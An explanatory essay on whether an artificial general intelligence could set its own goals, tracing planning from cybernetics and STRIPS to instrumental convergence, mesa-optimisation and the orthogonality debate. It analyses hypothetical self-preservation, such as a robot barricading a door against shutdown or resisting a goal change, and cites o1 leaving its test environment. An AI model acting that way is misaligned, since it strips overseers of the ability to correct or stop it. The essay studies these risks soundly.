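# Could an artificial general intelligence set its own goals and forecast outcomes?

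## What do "goal", "plan" and "forecast" mean when said of a machine?

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about whether an AGI would have its own goals and how well it could foresee the results of its actions. Much of their vocabulary is older than this dispute. Engineers had machines that steered toward a target by the 1940s and programs that planned by the end of the 1950s, and "goal" and "plan" had fairly exact meanings when applied to them.

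A machine's *goal* is an outcome that its behaviour serves to bring about, so that its actions change when circumstances change. *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a machine behaves this way. A thermostat is slightly goal-directed, and a chess program is more so. An *assigned goal* is one that a builder or user states. A *final goal* is one that a system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* (or sub-goal) is one that it pursues because it helps to reach another goal, as when a person catches a train to get to work.

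A *world model* is whatever inside a system lets it predict what will happen next, including the effects of its own actions. *Planning* means choosing actions by comparing their predicted results. A *forecast* is a probability that a person or system gives to an outcome before anyone knows it, and a *conditional forecast* is about what would happen if the system took a given action. A weather service can forecast rain without trying to cause it, so forecasting alone doesn't require a goal. Planning connects goals to forecasting because it requires a conditional forecast for each action under consideration.

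### Purpose with and without prediction

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would use tracking data to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project did not succeed, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing a gap between the present state of affairs and another one. He and Bigelow drew on this idea in a short paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, which helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

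Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, sorted behaviour by what an observer can see from outside, and left the inner workings of the animal or machine alone. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as heading for some final condition. Not every machine passes. A clock serves its maker's purpose, but there is no particular end state toward which its hands move. A torpedo that seeks its target does pass. It steers by negative feedback, which means that its distance from the goal at each moment produces a correction that makes the distance smaller. (If the correction is badly damped, the machine overshoots, turns back too hard and overshoots again, in wider and wider swings. The three authors saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more wildly the nearer a glass of water comes to the mouth.)

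They then divided purposeful behaviour with feedback into a kind that predicts and a kind that does not. An amoeba follows the source to which it reacts, without predicting. A cat that chases a mouse predicts, because it runs toward the place where the mouse is going to be. A bloodhound does not, because a scent carries information about place but not time, and so gives the dog no path to extrapolate. Predictions also differ in order, according to how many paths must be foreseen. The cat has to foresee only the mouse's path, while someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee both the target's path and the stone's.

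On this account a thing can have a goal without making any forecast, though it remains open whether that could hold for goals much more complicated than an amoeba's. The phrase "may interpret" is the weak spot, because an observer with enough imagination can read a goal into almost anything. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition of purposeful behaviour was relatively vague.

The essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes a thought experiment about two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One searches through the possible continuations and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up its move in a giant table that covers every position. As long as the rules stay the same, nobody watching the games can tell the two apart. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program, given the new rules, still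 plays perfectly, while the table program loses to any halfway competent opponent. Saying that a system has a goal is therefore useful when it lets us predict what the system will do in new circumstances. Whoever filled in the table presumably meant it to win, much as the clockmaker had a purpose for the clock, but that purpose was the person's and not the program's.

### Programs that plan

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959), in *Report on a general problem-solving program*, presented the General Problem Solver, which used a method called means-ends analysis. The program compares the present state with the goal state and identifies a difference between them. It then selects an operator (an action that changes the state) suited to reducing that kind of difference. If the operator cannot be applied yet, making it applicable becomes a sub-goal, and the program repeats the procedure for that sub-goal.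 The search was general, but according to the University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, the program still needed knowledge specific to each area, including a table linking differences to the operators that might reduce them.

Twelve years later, *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) applied the same strategy to Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The world model in STRIPS is a list of statements in formal logic, such as "the robot is at *a*" and "box 1 is at *b*". Each operator describes an action by its precondition (what must be true before the robot can act), a delete list (statements the action may make false) and an add list (statements it makes true).

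Everything that the delete list does not mention stays as it was. This assumption avoided a difficulty with an earlier planner by Cordell Green, which needed explicit rules for everything that an action left alone, for example that boxes stay where they are when the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) pointed out in a technical note, *STRIPS*, that Green's planner might then have to prove after every move that a given box had not shifted.

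A much smaller problem than theirs is enough to show the method. There are two rooms, A and B, with a door between them. The robot is in A and the box is in B. A person has typed in the goal "box in A" and two operators:

| Operator | Precondition | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go from *x* to *y* | robot in *x*; a door joins *x* and *y* | robot in *x* | robot in *y* |
| Push box from *x* to *y* | robot in *x*; box in *x*; a door joins *x* and *y* | robot in *x*; box in *x* | robot in *y*; box in *y* |

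The search then goes like this:

1. The program checks whether "box in A" follows from the model. It does not, so the missing statement is the difference to remove.
2. It searches the add lists for an operator that could supply "box in A", and finds "push box from *x* to A".
3. That operator requires the robot and the box to be in the same room *x*. The box is in B, so *x* is B. The robot is not in B, so "robot in B" becomes a sub-goal.
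4. "Go from A to B" would supply it, and its precondition already holds. The program applies the operator to the model: it strikes out "robot in A" and writes in "robot in B".
5. Now the push can apply. The program strikes out "robot in B" and "box in B" and writes in "robot in A" and "box in A". The goal follows from the new model, and the search stops.

The plan is to go from room A to room B and then push the box from B to A. The robot has not moved yet, because the program has so far worked only on a list of statements. Although the goal concerns room A, the robot will first leave it, because the program derived "robot in B" as an intermediate goal without anyone typing it in.

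The real program worked with a model of a corridor, four rooms, three boxes and a light switch too high for the robot to reach. STRIPS took just under two minutes of computing, mostly spent proving statements, to find a six-step plan for turning on the light. The robot goes to a box, climbs on it, climbs off, pushes it to the switch, climbs on again and turns on the light. The plan works, but the first climb is unnecessary. Fikes and Nilsson attributed it to the search, which followed one line deeply before trying others. They noted in a footnote that the robot could neither climb boxes nor work switches. The plan was therefore correct relative to the model, which listed abilities that the robot did not have.

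In all these programs, a person wrote both the goal and the add and delete lists, which are the rules of prediction. The program used those rules to search for a way to reach the goal. Fikes and Nilsson hoped that STRIPS would one day define new operators for itself from problems it had already solved. The program would then have written some of the prediction rules, but a person would still have written the goal.

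### When the model may be wrong

*STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) lists the assumptions of the STRIPS model: only one action happens at a time, actions take effectively no time, and nothing changes except through the planned actions. When Shakey carried out a plan in real rooms, the result often differed from the one the planner had computed. The team therefore added a monitor, which provided feedback, in the 1943 sense, to a system that had relied only on prediction. After each step, the monitor checked whether the conditions that the rest of the plan relied on still held. If they did not, it either repeated part of the plan or had the planner compute a new one.

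The monitor deals with surprises after they happen. The other remedy is to allow for them in advance, by replacing "this action leads to that result" with a probability. For each action, multiply the probability of each outcome by the value of that outcome, and add up the products:

expected value of an action = Σ (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (value of the outcome)

Suppose the robot can push the box through a narrow door or take a longer route through a wide one. Fast delivery is worth 10, slow delivery 8, and a jammed box 0. The box gets through the narrow door with probability 0.7 and through the wide one with probability 0.95. The narrow door then has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7.0 and the wide door 0.95 × 8 = 7.6, so a robot that maximises expected value takes the wide door. If someone measures the box and raises the first probability to 0.85, the narrow door's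 expected value rises to 8.5 and the robot takes that door instead, although its values have not changed. If slow delivery is then worth 9 instead of 8, the wide door's expected value rises to 8.55 and the robot takes the wide door again.

These probabilities are conditional forecasts, and the values represent the goal. The choice depends on both, so it is hard to infer either from the choice alone. Someone who sees the robot take the wide door cannot tell whether its model gives the narrow door a high chance of jamming or its values put little weight on speed.

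### Systems that learn

General-purpose AI systems now get their abilities from training, and almost nobody builds them by writing operators by hand. Two kinds of training matter most.

In *reinforcement learning*, a program repeatedly acts and receives a number called a reward, while an algorithm adjusts the program so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Because the total reward over time is what counts, such systems learn to take actions that bring less reward now but make more possible later, as Dung explains in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. Dung distinguishes two ways the resulting system can work. Under what he calls goal-directed control, the system represents how good various outcomes are and, separately, which actions lead to them, and computes expected values from the two. Under habitual control, it has learned a value for each action in each situation and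 does not represent the outcome. The two players of noughts and crosses differ in a similar way. We can't tell from the reward numbers alone which way a given system works.

A *large language model* begins as a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers arranged in layers. The training program runs text through the network, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the actual next token, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. Afterwards, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning to favour answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The model's most basic output is therefore a forecast about text, and showing that it can forecast events in the world takes further argument. A *language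 model agent* is a language model run in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line, so that it can act over many steps.

A trained network has no written goal or add list that researchers can inspect. People chose the rewards and the training text, and the algorithm set the network's weights. Researchers have to run experiments to find out whether anything like the model and search of STRIPS has formed inside it.

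### Whose goals?

An "early" goal-directed system can be one of the programs above or one of the first AGIs, which have yet to be built. The question about goals and forecasts applies to both, and the old programs help with the new case mainly because their parts are easy to tell apart. In STRIPS, for example, one can point to the goal and say who put it there. When the system is a trained one, "its own goals" may mean at least three different things.

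It may mean *instrumental goals*, steps that the system works out for itself to achieve something a person asked for. "Robot in B" is one, so in this sense machines have had goals of their own for more than half a century. A driverless taxi also sets instrumental goals when the passenger names the destination and the car chooses the turns.

It may also mean *learned goals*, which are any goals that training has produced in a system, whether or not anyone intended them. When people call learned goals the system's own, they mean the unintended ones. Suppose that trainers reward a robot for bringing a box to room A, and that the box is the only red thing around in every training run. The robot may learn to fetch boxes or to fetch red things. Either goal fits the rewards, and nobody finds out which one it learned until something else red, such as a chair, turns up. Dung's example of a highly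 autonomous creature, a cat that acquires new preferences over its lifetime, seems to belong here too, because the preferences are the cat's own but it would be odd to say that the cat had selected them.

However, people often picture a *self-chosen goal*, which is a final goal that a system adopts by its own selection or reflection, as a person might give up a career in banking because they have come to care about something else. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) write that humans still specify most of the goals of AI agents, while the agents have some freedom over sub-goals and how to carry out plans. They add that the idea of agency doesn't require this arrangement, since humans and other natural agents also revise their final goals. Their description covers the goals that people assign, but a system can also have a tendency from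 training that nobody has noticed.

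## Why would a general intelligence come to have objectives nobody gave it?

STRIPS worked out "robot in B" for itself, and this bothered nobody, because anyone who wanted the box moved would have agreed to it. The concern about an AGI is that it may pursue things its builders would have refused. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. A system that plans long tasks well will adopt sub-goals that nobody stated, and a few of those sub-goals serve almost any task.
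2. Training a system to succeed at long tasks can leave it with a goal that its trainers did not intend.
3. People want long tasks done without supervision, so they will build systems that plan and will train them on such tasks.

Planning produces instrumental goals, and training produces learned goals. Demand gives us reason to expect that people will build systems that plan and are trained, though it doesn't produce either kind of goal by itself. If people do build them, either planning or training could be enough to give some of them objectives that nobody assigned, but it doesn't follow that any of them would choose its own goals.

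### Sub-goals that serve almost any task

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show the same few tendencies. He called them drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He expected such a system to study and improve its own workings, make its goals explicit and guard them against change, protect itself from harm, and gather resources and use them efficiently. He also expected it to make its choices more consistent, or coherent, a prediction that rests on theorems from economics.

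Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that without very careful design this robot will resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. It would resist being switched off even without a fear of death, because it can't play chess while off, which makes being off a very bad outcome by its own measure. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the point about self-protection to a single sentence, which Omohundro said his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining to friends.

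The idea is now usually called instrumental convergence, a name the Oxford philosopher Bostrom gave it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that some instrumental goals make an agent more likely to reach its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list resembles Omohundro's: self-preservation, unchanged final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An agent has reason to keep a final goal unchanged because it is more likely to work for that goal next year if it still has it then. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that takes on a new final goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that nobody would say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, even though people with very different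 aims all have reason to do it.

The robot in the two-room problem can show how an assigned goal leads to a sub-goal of this kind. Suppose that someone tells it to get as many boxes as possible from room B into room A by evening. There are 100 boxes, which is a full day's work. Room A has a second door, to the corridor, and on half of all days a caretaker comes through it at noon and switches off any machine that is running. By noon the robot will have moved 50 boxes. If it simply gets on with the job, the expected result is

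0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75 boxes.

The robot could instead first push some heavy boxes against the corridor door to keep the caretaker out. That takes as long as moving 10 boxes and leaves time for 90. Since 90 is more than 75, a robot that maximises the expected number of boxes will build the barricade. The person who typed in the goal never mentioned the caretaker, and the robot places no value on staying switched on for its own sake. It derived "keep the caretaker out" using the same kind of reasoning, and the same ability to push boxes, that produced "robot in B".

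Small changes to the problem are enough to stop the robot building the barricade. If it has to move only one box, it finishes long before noon, and the barricade would only waste time. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation likewise assumes a final goal that extends some way into the future. A modest goal isn't complete protection, though. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep acquiring resources to recount the paperclips, because each recount makes it slightly more probable that there are 32. It would continue as long as recounting had no downside and no other action had a higher expected value.

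The builder could also make the robot value a clear door. Blocking the door gains 15 boxes, so a penalty worth more than 15 boxes is enough to stop it. Omohundro had this kind of counteracting in mind, and it works if the builder has thought of doors, but it doesn't stop the robot from hiding from the caretaker in room B. Omohundro expected capable systems to treat each barrier as another problem to solve, and Bostrom noted that we may be able to predict an agent's sub-goal without being able to predict how the agent will pursue it. A builder who has to list forbidden actions one by one is therefore in a weak position. General restraints, such as a high value on obeying whoever is in charge of the switch, look more promising, if anyone can instil them.

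The barricade also depends on the robot's world model. If the model leaves out the caretaker, or the rule that a robot moves nothing while it is off, the search will never find the plan. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built this requirement into his description of the systems worth worrying about. They meet three conditions:

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best people at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
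- *Agentic planning*: it has objectives, uses models of the world to plan how to reach them, and acts on those plans.
- *Strategic awareness*: its models are good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or losing power over people and the environment. A system of this kind could say what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off about as well as a person could, and it would use that knowledge in its plans.

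AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, plans in this sense. But as Carlsmith points out, its model covers only the board, so it has no strategic awareness. Ordinary chess programs also lack it, and they don't resist being unplugged. Omohundro's chess robot would need to know a great deal about the world outside chess before it behaved as he predicts.

Even an agent that has this knowledge may not find it worthwhile to seek power. Bostrom draws his most dramatic conclusions about a superintelligence without rivals, which could gather resources across space with almost no effort. He concedes that agents without such technology, or with competitors of similar strength, may often do better not to acquire more resources. The first AGIs would probably be in this weaker position, with many other capable systems around them and people watching them.

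A general system might not reason like the robot. One account of agency breaks it into six abilities, which a system can have to different degrees. The system understands that it is part of the world. It considers long sequences of actions, judges them by their outcomes, and gives weight to effects that are far away or far in the future. It acts as a unit on the plan it judges best, and it revises the plan when circumstances change. A system could be very intelligent and still lack several of these abilities. For example, one that learned only from third-person descriptions might have an excellent model of the world that doesn't include itself. On this account, intelligence alone doesn't produce agency, and training has to select for it. Humans may be a misleading example because evolution gave us a taste for power directly, so it is hard to tell how much of our pursuit of money and influence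 comes from working out that power is useful.

So the planning premise holds up well for a system that has long-range goals and a broad world model, and that chooses actions by their results. Whether an AGI would be such a system depends largely on how people train it.

### Goals that training leaves behind

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when a trained network would itself be an optimiser. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. A training algorithm is an optimiser, because it searches for network settings that score well. The trained network may be like the bottle cap,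 or it may be a second optimiser with its own objective. They call the second case *mesa-optimisation*.

Their argument that training might favour internal search is that search saves effort when the work is varied. They measure effort in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies (rules for choosing actions) still under consideration. The training algorithm has *P* bits to spend, and the system will face *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. If the trained system does *x* bits of searching for itself whenever it acts, the training algorithm first has to spend *f*(*x*) bits on building that ability. It spreads whatever is left over the *N* situations. The total effort that goes into each situation is then

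(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *P* is 100 and that building a search of strength *x* takes *x*² bits.

| Kinds of situation (*N*) | Best strength of search (*x*) | Bits per situation with that search | Bits per situation with no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

With two kinds of situation, the ability to search hardly matters, and training does nearly as well by preparing a fixed response to each. With twenty, the ability to search doubles the effort that goes into each situation, and training does best by putting everything into search. Noughts and crosses is close to the first case, because simple rules are enough for perfect play. An AGI would face many more kinds of situation than the last row shows, because it has to cope with most of what people do.

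Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and list several reasons for doubt. Training changes a network in small steps, so it may never produce a search procedure if a partial one is useless. A training process that penalises slow answers would favour ready-made responses over search. Search also helps only when the system can predict the results of its options fairly well. The argument about goals doesn't need such a narrow definition of an optimiser. People have goals even though nobody has found an explicitly represented objective in the human brain, and a network could likewise acquire an unintended goal without containing anything that looks like a search.

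If training does produce a goal, the rewards don't determine which one, as with the robot that may have learned to fetch boxes or red things. In a similar example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. If the doors are blue in later mazes, it may head for other red objects instead. Its skill at navigating mazes would carry over, but it would use that skill to reach the wrong objects.

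Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as a full-scale example. Evolution selects organisms roughly by how many copies of their genes they leave. It produced human brains that can plan, yet some people decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this comparison as an evocative analogy and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. It does show that a selection process can produce planners with goals different from the one it selects for, but not how often that happens when engineers choose the process and can inspect and correct the results along the way.

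Trainers can also build the mismatch into the reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means. If trainers give the robot extra reward for keeping its battery full, because robots with full batteries move more boxes, training may produce a robot that goes back to its charger while boxes are still waiting. The trainers' instrumental goal would then have become something like a final goal for the robot. Resources and continued operation are useful for so many tasks that trainers will often be tempted to reward them.

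In the most common reinforcement learning methods, reward only strengthens whatever processing led to it, so we cannot assume that a system trained this way would want reward. The assumption may seem natural because textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward signal.

Suppose that a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts a piece of rubbish in a bin. While the robot is doing this, its network is processing rubbish and bins, so the button strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and put it away. Later the robot may discover what the button does. It has no obvious reason to seize the button, because nothing in its training has strengthened a habit of aiming at button presses. It even has a reason to leave the button alone. If it began to press the button itself, the training would gradually turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish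 on the floor, and a robot that aims at a tidy room would want to avoid that. (This is Bostrom's point about unchanged goals.)

Training keeps the networks that earn the most reward, but those networks don't necessarily seek reward. If a robot earns reward exactly when rubbish reaches the bin, training selects for getting rubbish into the bin just as strongly as for getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected for copied genes without giving people a desire to copy their genes.

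The reasoning about the button applies to a robot that knows nothing when its training begins. A large language model has read a great deal about reward before reinforcement learning starts, including many stories about AI systems that will do anything to get it. Such a model may already produce thoughts about earning reward, and training could then strengthen them. This makes a reward-seeking system more likely than the example of the rubbish robot suggests. However, cheating in training is weak evidence that a system seeks reward. A program that passes a test by copying in the expected answers is exploiting a loophole in the task, and may not be aiming to increase the number that the training algorithm records.

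This is consistent with the premise that training can leave a system with an unintended goal, but trainers can't infer from the reward what that goal would be. The system may want neither what they were rewarding nor the reward itself.

*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* raises a more serious doubt about the comparison with living things. Organisms have drives because evolution selected them for surviving on their own, whereas developers select AI systems for predicting text, answering questions and following instructions. By default, this produces systems that work on the tasks they are given and have no projects of their own. This is a good reason to doubt that an AGI would care about survival for its own sake. It is a weaker reason to doubt that an AGI would pursue survival as a sub-goal, since that requires only a long enough task. The argument also gets weaker as training tasks get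 longer, because an agent that has to work for several days does better if it can recover from failures and find ways around obstacles.

*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* predicts the opposite: training on hard problems makes systems "driven" whether or not anyone wants that. It argues that tenacity is useful even when its target is slightly off, as it was for prehistoric people who pursued a hot meal or a sharper axe. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's model o1, which had learned to solve puzzles in general and had no special training in hacking, got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. o1's actions served the task it had been given, so the incident illustrates an unforeseen sub-goal but is much weaker evidence that training had given o1 a different final goal.

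### Why people would build such systems

Whether a general intelligence develops its own objectives depends largely on whether developers train it to plan and act over long periods. They could instead build only tools, which answer questions and leave people to act on the answers. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this arrangement would be unstable, because customers usually want an answer to help them do something, as a driver asks for directions in order to reach a destination.

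Having people check an AI system's work also slows it down. If a system takes nine hours to do a job and a person takes another hour to check it, skipping the check saves a tenth of the time. If a later system does the same job in one hour, skipping the check saves half. As the AI improves, its owner gives up more speed by keeping a person involved, and at some point the person may no longer add anything. Branwen gives the example of advanced chess, in which people played with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From around 2007, the human partner's mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

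Branwen's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as quicker. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next, which helps it learn. It can also decline to act, so it should never do worse than a tool, as long as it has learned when declining is best.

Carlsmith also thinks that usefulness is the main reason to expect systems that plan with strategic awareness. Running a company or a research programme seems to consist largely of choosing actions by their likely results. His other two reasons are that training a planner with a broad picture of the world may be the most efficient way to get a system that can learn new tasks from little data, and that planning may develop by accident in a system trained for something else, such as predicting text.

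Carlsmith is cautious about this argument. He thinks people have a poor record when they predict that a machine will need some ability because humans use it for the same task. He also describes how a company might automate its chief executive's long-term planning with several systems, none of which plans in the full sense. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, another predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and another divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together they pursue the company's earnings, although no single system does, and people can take over some of the parts as a check.

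The same point limits the economic argument in general. People want help reaching their goals, so the person and the AI need to be effective *together*. The AI doesn't have to pursue anything over the long term by itself. A manager could decide each morning what an agent should do, and the agent could plan for that day and no further. This might be extremely productive, and it would give the agent much less reason to care about next year, although an agent that can plan very well for one day could still do harm within it. But the arrangement relies on the manager's decisions being worth waiting for. If the AI has much better judgment, its owner will be tempted to hand over the decisions too.

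In 2021, Carlsmith thought that the AI systems of the time lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. As of December 2026, there is clear demand for agents. Companies sell language model agents as ordinary products, and these agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Aren't AIs just tools?* says that the laboratories are trying to build agents because their users want them. Training on internet text also teaches a model a lot about computers, companies and off switches, so we can't rely on it being ignorant of the wider world, as we can with a chess program. Only experiments can show whether a given agent uses this knowledge when it plans.

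Branwen was therefore right about what people would buy, but less accurate about how the systems would learn. Language model agents get much of their knowledge from predicting a fixed collection of text, which is about as tool-like as training can be, and learn to act afterwards. Still, people with goals wrote most of that text. Branwen says the danger of agents hidden inside tools seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3, an early large language model, could play the part of an agent after training on prediction alone.

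So far, demand has mainly given agents more freedom over means, because customers are paying to hand over a task without thinking about the steps. This fits Chai and Railton's description from July 2026, in which people still specify most of the goals and agents have some latitude over sub-goals. As tasks get longer, agents have stronger reasons to protect their own operation and gather resources, even if every final goal still comes from a person.

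Customers want robots to be controllable as well as powerful. A company whose robots barricade doors will lose business, so the market discourages unwanted objectives that people can see. It has much less effect on objectives that don't yet change what a robot does. For example, if every box in the warehouse is red, a robot that fetches red things will sell as well as one that fetches boxes.

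## Could a machine choose or change its final goals?

A robot that has learned to fetch red things didn't choose that goal, even though nobody gave it the goal. Totschnig (2020) points out in *Fully Autonomous AI* that engineers and philosophers mean different things by "autonomy". Engineers call a driverless car autonomous because it finds its own way to a destination. Philosophers call an agent autonomous if it decides its own goal or principle, which Kant called giving oneself the law. Totschnig argues that a general AI could be autonomous in the philosophers' sense. He says this is a minority view, since most writers on the long-term future of AI think a rational machine would never change its final goal.

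### Why a planner would keep the goal it has

Suppose that the box-moving robot moves 100 boxes a day and could press a button to replace its goal with watering the office plants. It makes this decision like any other, by predicting the result of each option and scoring it. If it leaves the button alone, it will move 100 boxes tomorrow, which scores 100. If it presses the button, the plants will thrive but it will move no boxes, which scores 0 because the robot is still counting boxes when it decides. It therefore leaves the button alone. It would score the two futures very differently with the new goal, but it would have that goal only after pressing the button.

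An agent of this kind changes its final goal only if it expects the change to serve the goal it already has. That can happen. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. A far more powerful machine captures it, reads its code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the prisoner rewrites its goal. (Häggström notes that this depends on the machine's theory of rational choice. Functional decision theory, a recent and controversial proposal, seems to make the prisoner refuse, and resistance to blackmail was part of the reason for proposing it.)

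The reasoning about the button also gives the robot a reason to resist other people. If an engineer comes to type in the new goal herself, there will be 100 fewer boxes a day, so the robot has the same motive to keep her out as it had to keep out the caretaker.

All this describes an ideal planner, and the computer scientist Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, doubts that anyone will build one. A perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality, so any real agent will sometimes mispredict. It might install an update to make itself faster and accidentally change its goal. Real systems may also settle for a good enough action because finding the best one takes too long, or prefer a safe option to a risky one with a higher expected value. In some branches of AI, a goal is a state that the system either reaches or doesn't, such as having *enough*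 paperclips, and the system need not have a final goal.

People do change their final goals, but defenders of the standard view think this is because people are a jumble of instincts and social influences, while programmers can give a machine one clear goal. That reply is much less convincing now that machines are trained networks. Nobody writes a trained network's goals, and the goals that training produces may be as jumbled as a person's.

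### Goals that shift as understanding grows

Totschnig's own objection would apply even to a tidy machine. He thinks the standard argument is wrong to treat an agent's final goal as separate from its picture of the world, because an agent has to understand its goal in terms of what it knows, and what a general intelligence knows will keep changing. The two do look separate in a driverless car, which someone could just as easily program to knock over stop signs.

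Suppose builders take down the wall between the robot's two rooms. The person who typed in the goal never thought about this, so the robot has to decide whether the boxes from room B are now in room A or whether room A no longer exists. Totschnig borrows a more extreme example from the philosopher Petersen, in which a machine has used up all the paper and all the people who might clip it. It is then unclear whether a bent piece of wire still counts as a paperclip. If it doesn't, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips has no reason to turn the universe into bent wire.

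Totschnig argues that technical language has the same problem, because technical terms depend on theories that may turn out to be wrong. If we inherited an instruction about phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, we could drop the instruction as meaningless or try to work out what its writers would have wanted if they had known more chemistry. Bostrom conceded that an AI might go through upheavals of this kind and come to understand its final value quite differently from its programmers. He hoped the change would be benign, but left open how to make it so.

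This seems right, and it is a problem for anyone hoping to control a powerful system with a well-worded goal. It is less clear that the machine has chosen anything. Totschnig counts reinterpretation as full autonomy for all practical purposes, since nobody could predict where it would end. But a judge deciding what an old traffic law means for electric scooters isn't free to pick whatever law she likes, even if nobody can predict her ruling.

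Totschnig makes a further argument, which he considers incontrovertible. He argues that a general intelligence would understand what goals are, including that a goal gives anyone a reason to pursue it only if it serves some value. It would therefore look for values and adopt goals to match. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from the agent's own will, but Totschnig expects the machine to change its original goal whichever view is right. He concludes that we needn't fear a machine that turns everything into paperclips, but also can't hope for an obedient one.

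The step from understanding to motivation is doubtful. Most people know that they like sugar because it was scarce when their ancestors evolved, and they still enjoy it. Totschnig's machine, by contrast, would have to lose interest in its goal when it found that nothing justifies it. If values come from the agent's own will, it is hard to see why the machine couldn't simply keep the goal it already has.

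Even a machine that tests its goals against values may have got those values from its builders. Dennis describes a system with a hierarchy of objectives, in which serving humanity ranks above making paperclips. Once the system judges that the world has enough paperclips, it chooses something else to make. Totschnig would presumably deny that this machine is fully autonomous, because its top objective is fixed. Dennis thinks many people would still call it autonomous, and that an AI could be both autonomous and friendly if its builders can fix its values accurately.

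Each side says the other pictures the machine wrongly. Bostrom warned against imagining it as a person, while Totschnig complains that his opponents imagine it as a present-day computer program. Segerdahl (2022), discussing Totschnig's paper on a research ethics blog, wondered whether it makes sense at all to look for the right human self-image to project onto future AI.

### Can any level of intelligence go with any goal?

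Totschnig attacks what Bostrom called the *orthogonality thesis*, the view that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. For example, a brilliant machine might care only about counting grains of sand.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. A foot soldier who carries out an order cleverly shows this skill. A general also has to keep asking what the problem is, and may give up a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to step back as part of *general intelligence*. They accept that a merely instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly, but they argue that a machine would need general intelligence to threaten humanity's survival. A program that considers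 only the Go board poses no such threat, however well it plays. To pose one, it would have to step back far enough to see that it could bribe its opponent, or that it can't win while it is switched off. They ask why a machine that could do this would stop before noticing that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström answers that it might well notice the question. A superintelligent machine can think about anything that people can think about, including whether its goal is a good one. But being able to consider a claim is different from accepting it, and intelligence makes an agent *less* likely to accept some claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then the claim that keeping promises is better than breaking them, other things being equal, is simply false. If "better" means "breaks fewer of the Ten Commandments", the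 machine may agree and carry on as before, since its goal has nothing to do with the Commandments. For reflection to turn the machine toward morality, Häggström thinks, three things have to be true:

- *Moral realism*: there are objective moral truths.
- *Moral cognitivism*, in a strong form: any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are.
- *Moral internalism*, also in a strong form: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

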